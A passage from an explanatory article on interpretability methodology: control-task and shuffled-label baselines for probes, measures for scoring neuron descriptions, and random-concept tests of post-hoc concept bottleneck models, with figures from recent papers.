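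*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy reflects the probe itself. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48 percent on random tags, 19.80 points less than on real ones. That difference, the probe's selectivity, was the lowest in the comparison, though other experiments in the paper had suggested the opposite ranking. Random tags are easier to learn from activations that identify each word clearly, so a high control accuracy can come from the model as well as the probe. This fits what Hewitt and Liang found when they compared layers.

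*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting bits instead of subtracting accuracies. The count is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that go into describing the probe or learning it along the way. Memorizing thousands of words takes many bits, so the count reflects how hard the labels are to learn, which accuracy does not measure.

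Selectivity is best used as a check on the probe. If selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Even a high value doesn't measure how much the model knows.

### Baselines in probing studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies still use the original design. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, gives each distinct word a random part of speech and relabels the whole dataset to match. Others cite Hewitt and Liang but shuffle the labels across individual examples, so "dog" may be an adverb in one sentence and a verb in the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, and omits the rule that a word must get the same label each time it appears.

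No probe, however flexible, can learn anything from randomly shuffled labels that helps on new examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models scored between 69 and 91 percent on a three-way task, and with shuffled labels they averaged 33.2 percent, about chance. That is a good check that no test answers leaked into training, but it doesn't show whether the probes memorize easily, because probes that do and probes that don't would both score about 33 percent.

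*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) also uses shuffled labels as a control. It defines selectivity as the difference between the probe's accuracy and the control's, divided by the control's accuracy. By that formula, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe would score 0.37 instead of 26.0 points (own calculation). The paper gives values above 0.5 as an example of high selectivity, but for a concept with a base rate of 84 percent, where a shuffled control scores about 84 percent, a perfect probe reaches only 0.19 (own calculation).

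#### Groups that share a usual answer

The better baselines account for what a probe could infer without the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such baselines. Its probes use internal states from successive positions in a language model's written reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying the position.

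One control gives all states at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only how often that position succeeds. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The probes therefore distinguish between states at the same position.

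*Refit the Probe* (2026) also accounts for guessing from position in tasks on sequences of symbols. Guesses based only on position score 50.0, 24.2 and 17.7 percent on its three tasks. When the researchers swapped whole sequences of labels between examples, probes scored within about a quarter of a percentage point of those figures. On the real labels, they scored between 94 and 100 percent.

A shuffled-label baseline can be far too low when a probe can use cues unrelated to the concept. The probes in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) test whether a language model has memorized a text. With shuffled labels, they score near 0.5. A stricter baseline, which measures how easily a probe can tell texts apart for reasons other than memorization, reaches about 0.7 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.75 would therefore be well above the shuffled-label baseline but might not be evidence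 of memorization.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a classifier that uses only features of the wording, which serves the same purpose as the background baseline for birds. It also reports the probe's performance on a random compression of the activations to 64 numbers, but notes that this is not a guessing level because the compressed activations still contain information about the concept.

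#### Random directions and the best of many layers

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a direction in a model's activations separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. The trained direction reaches an AUC of at least 0.7, while random directions stay near 0.5 at every layer. The average of the random directions has to be near 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.8 into 0.2 and both directions are equally likely. The individual results also stayed close to 0.5, and this is the useful evidence. If they had often landed at 0.3 or 0.7, random directions would have separated the prompts about as well as the trained one, apart from the sign.

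Choosing the best layer after seeing the results raises the score that guessing can produce. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the labels for a probe that predicts whether a model's medical answers are correct. The average AUC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layers averaged 0.557 (own calculation) and one reached 0.622. Probes trained on the real labels scored between 0.71 and 0.77, so the finding still holds. A paper that reports an AUC of 0.60 from its best layer should compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels, not with 0.5.

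### Matching a neuron to a description

To describe a single neuron, researchers usually start from its activations and look for words that fit them. A neuron that is active for dogs and cats but not for other animals might get the description "pets". To check the description, they label each input by whether it fits, then compare the labels with the neuron's activity. Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng examined 18 ways of scoring that comparison in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

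Two tests start with the correct description of a neuron and corrupt the labels that mark which inputs fit it. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that fit, to imitate a description that is too narrow, such as "dogs". The extra-labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, to imitate a description that is too broad, such as "animals". Both changes should lower the score. A measure passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in more than 90 percent of cases. The tests covered real neurons and probes in eight settings, which included images and text, and simulated neurons that match their description exactly.

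Accuracy fails both tests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a pet, a base rate of 1 percent, and the neuron is active on exactly those 100. Removing half of the pet labels lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99.5 percent. Doubling the original 100 labels by adding 100 incorrect ones lowers it only to 99.0 percent. A description that fits none of the images, such as "submarine", also scores 99.0 percent. In each case, at least 9,800 images neither activate the neuron nor fit the description, and they determine almost the whole score.

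Accuracy still formally passes at this base rate because both drops exceed 0.001. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, it fails because missing labels lower it by only 0.0005. On real neurons, accuracy fell enough to pass in only 24 percent of cases with missing labels and 70 percent of cases with extra labels.

Other measures give these scores in the same example, where the correct description always scores 1 (own calculations). The last column shows the overall test result.

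| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 | fails both |
| Share of active inputs that fit the description | 0.50 | 1 | fails extra labels |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron | 1 | 0.50 | fails missing labels |
| Balanced accuracy over active and inactive inputs | 0.75 | 0.995 | fails extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy over fitting and other inputs | 0.997 | 0.75 | fails missing labels |
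| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | passes |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 | passes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | passes |

Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. AUC fails in the same two ways as balanced accuracy, depending on whether the neuron's activity or the description is taken as the truth. Cosine similarity passes. Average precision also passes when the neuron's activity is taken as the truth, but is borderline when the description is. Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, fails both tests.

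The earlier case for balanced accuracy and AUC still holds despite these failures, because it concerned predictors of one fixed concept. Someone describing a neuron has to choose between concepts with different base rates, such as "dogs", "pets" and "animals". They can't make that choice using a measure whose score barely changes when 50 labels are missing or 100 extra ones are added among 10,000 images.

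Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Their simulated neurons were active on at most half of the inputs, so the tests don't cover common concepts. If a neuron is active on 84 percent of a set of bird photographs, the description "bird" has an F1 of 0.91 even though it fits every photograph.

They also checked how well each measure picks out the correct description of neurons whose function is known, mostly in a model's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81 and accuracy 0.72. But balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on inputs that fit the description and accuracy on those that don't, also scored 0.81 despite failing the missing-labels test. The tests reveal real weaknesses but don't fully predict which measure works best in practice.

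#### Looking only at the strongest activations

A common way to check a description is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. For the pets neuron, these would all be photographs of dogs and cats. "Pets" fits them all, but so do "animals" and "photographs". The raters never see the bears and flamingos that leave the neuron inactive, so a description can get a perfect score even if it is too broad.

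This score is the share of a neuron's activating inputs that fit its description. Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. No neuron's recall fell in the extra-labels test.

Adding a few random inputs doesn't solve the problem. Some studies of language models combine strongly activating inputs with random ones, but correlation failed the extra-labels test on a sample with 25 of each. For a concept with a base rate of 1 percent, doubling the labels mislabels about 1 in 100 of the inputs that lack the concept, so 78 percent of such samples would have no wrong labels among their random inputs (own calculation).

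Researchers use these shortcuts because labeling only the top inputs takes much less work. Generating images from the description also takes little work, but it tends to favor descriptions that are too narrow. This is because the generated images count as fitting and all the ordinary ones as not fitting, even though some ordinary images do show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having people judge the top inputs and using generated images to test whether the concept activates the neuron.

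Even a careful score needs a baseline from an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many rarely active features, to trained language models and to copies with random weights. In many settings, automatically written descriptions of the features scored about equally well for both. A random model can still have features that respond to particular words, so a high-scoring description alone doesn't show that training produced the feature.

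### Bottlenecks made of random concepts

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models use probes to build a new classifier. They read concept scores from a trained network's activations and predict the final label from those scores. High final accuracy does not necessarily mean that the concepts are good.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept scores with random projections, which are randomly weighted sums of the activations. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of projections and approached that of the original network. Bottlenecks with the same number of named concepts were only marginally more accurate.

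Random scores work because they can preserve everything in the activations. Suppose the activations vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers. Random weights P turn them into scores c = PUz. With at least m scores, there are enough equations to solve for the unknowns:

z = (PU)⁺c,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalized inverse of a matrix. The final classifier can therefore recover the activations and do what the original network did. Real activations fit this description only approximately, but the experiment shows that the approximation can be good enough.

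In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with irrelevant names. Their linear bottlenecks scored over 85 percent on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, whether the concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings of letters. When both stages are linear, they amount to one linear classifier, and the names of the intermediate scores make no difference.

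The choice of concepts mattered once a nonlinear step was added to the concept stage. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from about 85 percent to about 60 percent (own calculation). Guessing among 100 classes would score about 1 percent. Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare relevant and irrelevant concept sets. The two sets should be the same size, because a larger number of random scores preserves more information. The difference in accuracy then shows how much the named concepts add to the final task, but not whether each score matches its name.

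Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the names on drawings that each show one object of known shape, color and texture, in 36 classes. They measured concept accuracy directly and also replaced the trained final classifier with the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts.

| Concept labels used in training | Concept accuracy | Final accuracy, trained classifier | Final accuracy, correct rule |
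|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy is no help in detecting the failures. The concept accuracies should be compared with the score from always answering "absent". If the 36 classes are all the combinations of a shape, a color and a texture, there are 10 to 13 concepts, three of which are present in each drawing, so that baseline would be 70 to 77 percent (own calculation). The model trained on very different images does little or no better, and the one trained on CLIP's labels does worse. Yet applying the correct rule to that model's scores still gives the right class 54 percent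 of the time, so the scores contain information that is lost when they are converted to yes-or-no answers.

With Grounding DINO's labels, concept accuracy was above the baseline, but a 15 percent error rate across 10 to 13 concepts means one to two wrong values per drawing on average. Even with the correct rule, the model names the right class only 4 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for guessing.

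Random noise did much less damage. The model trained with it matched only 75 percent of the noisy labels but 98 percent of the true ones, so an evaluator who had only the noisy labels would have badly underestimated it. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that random mistakes tend to cancel out during training, while the model learns consistent ones, such as labeling a boat wherever there is water, as part of the concept.
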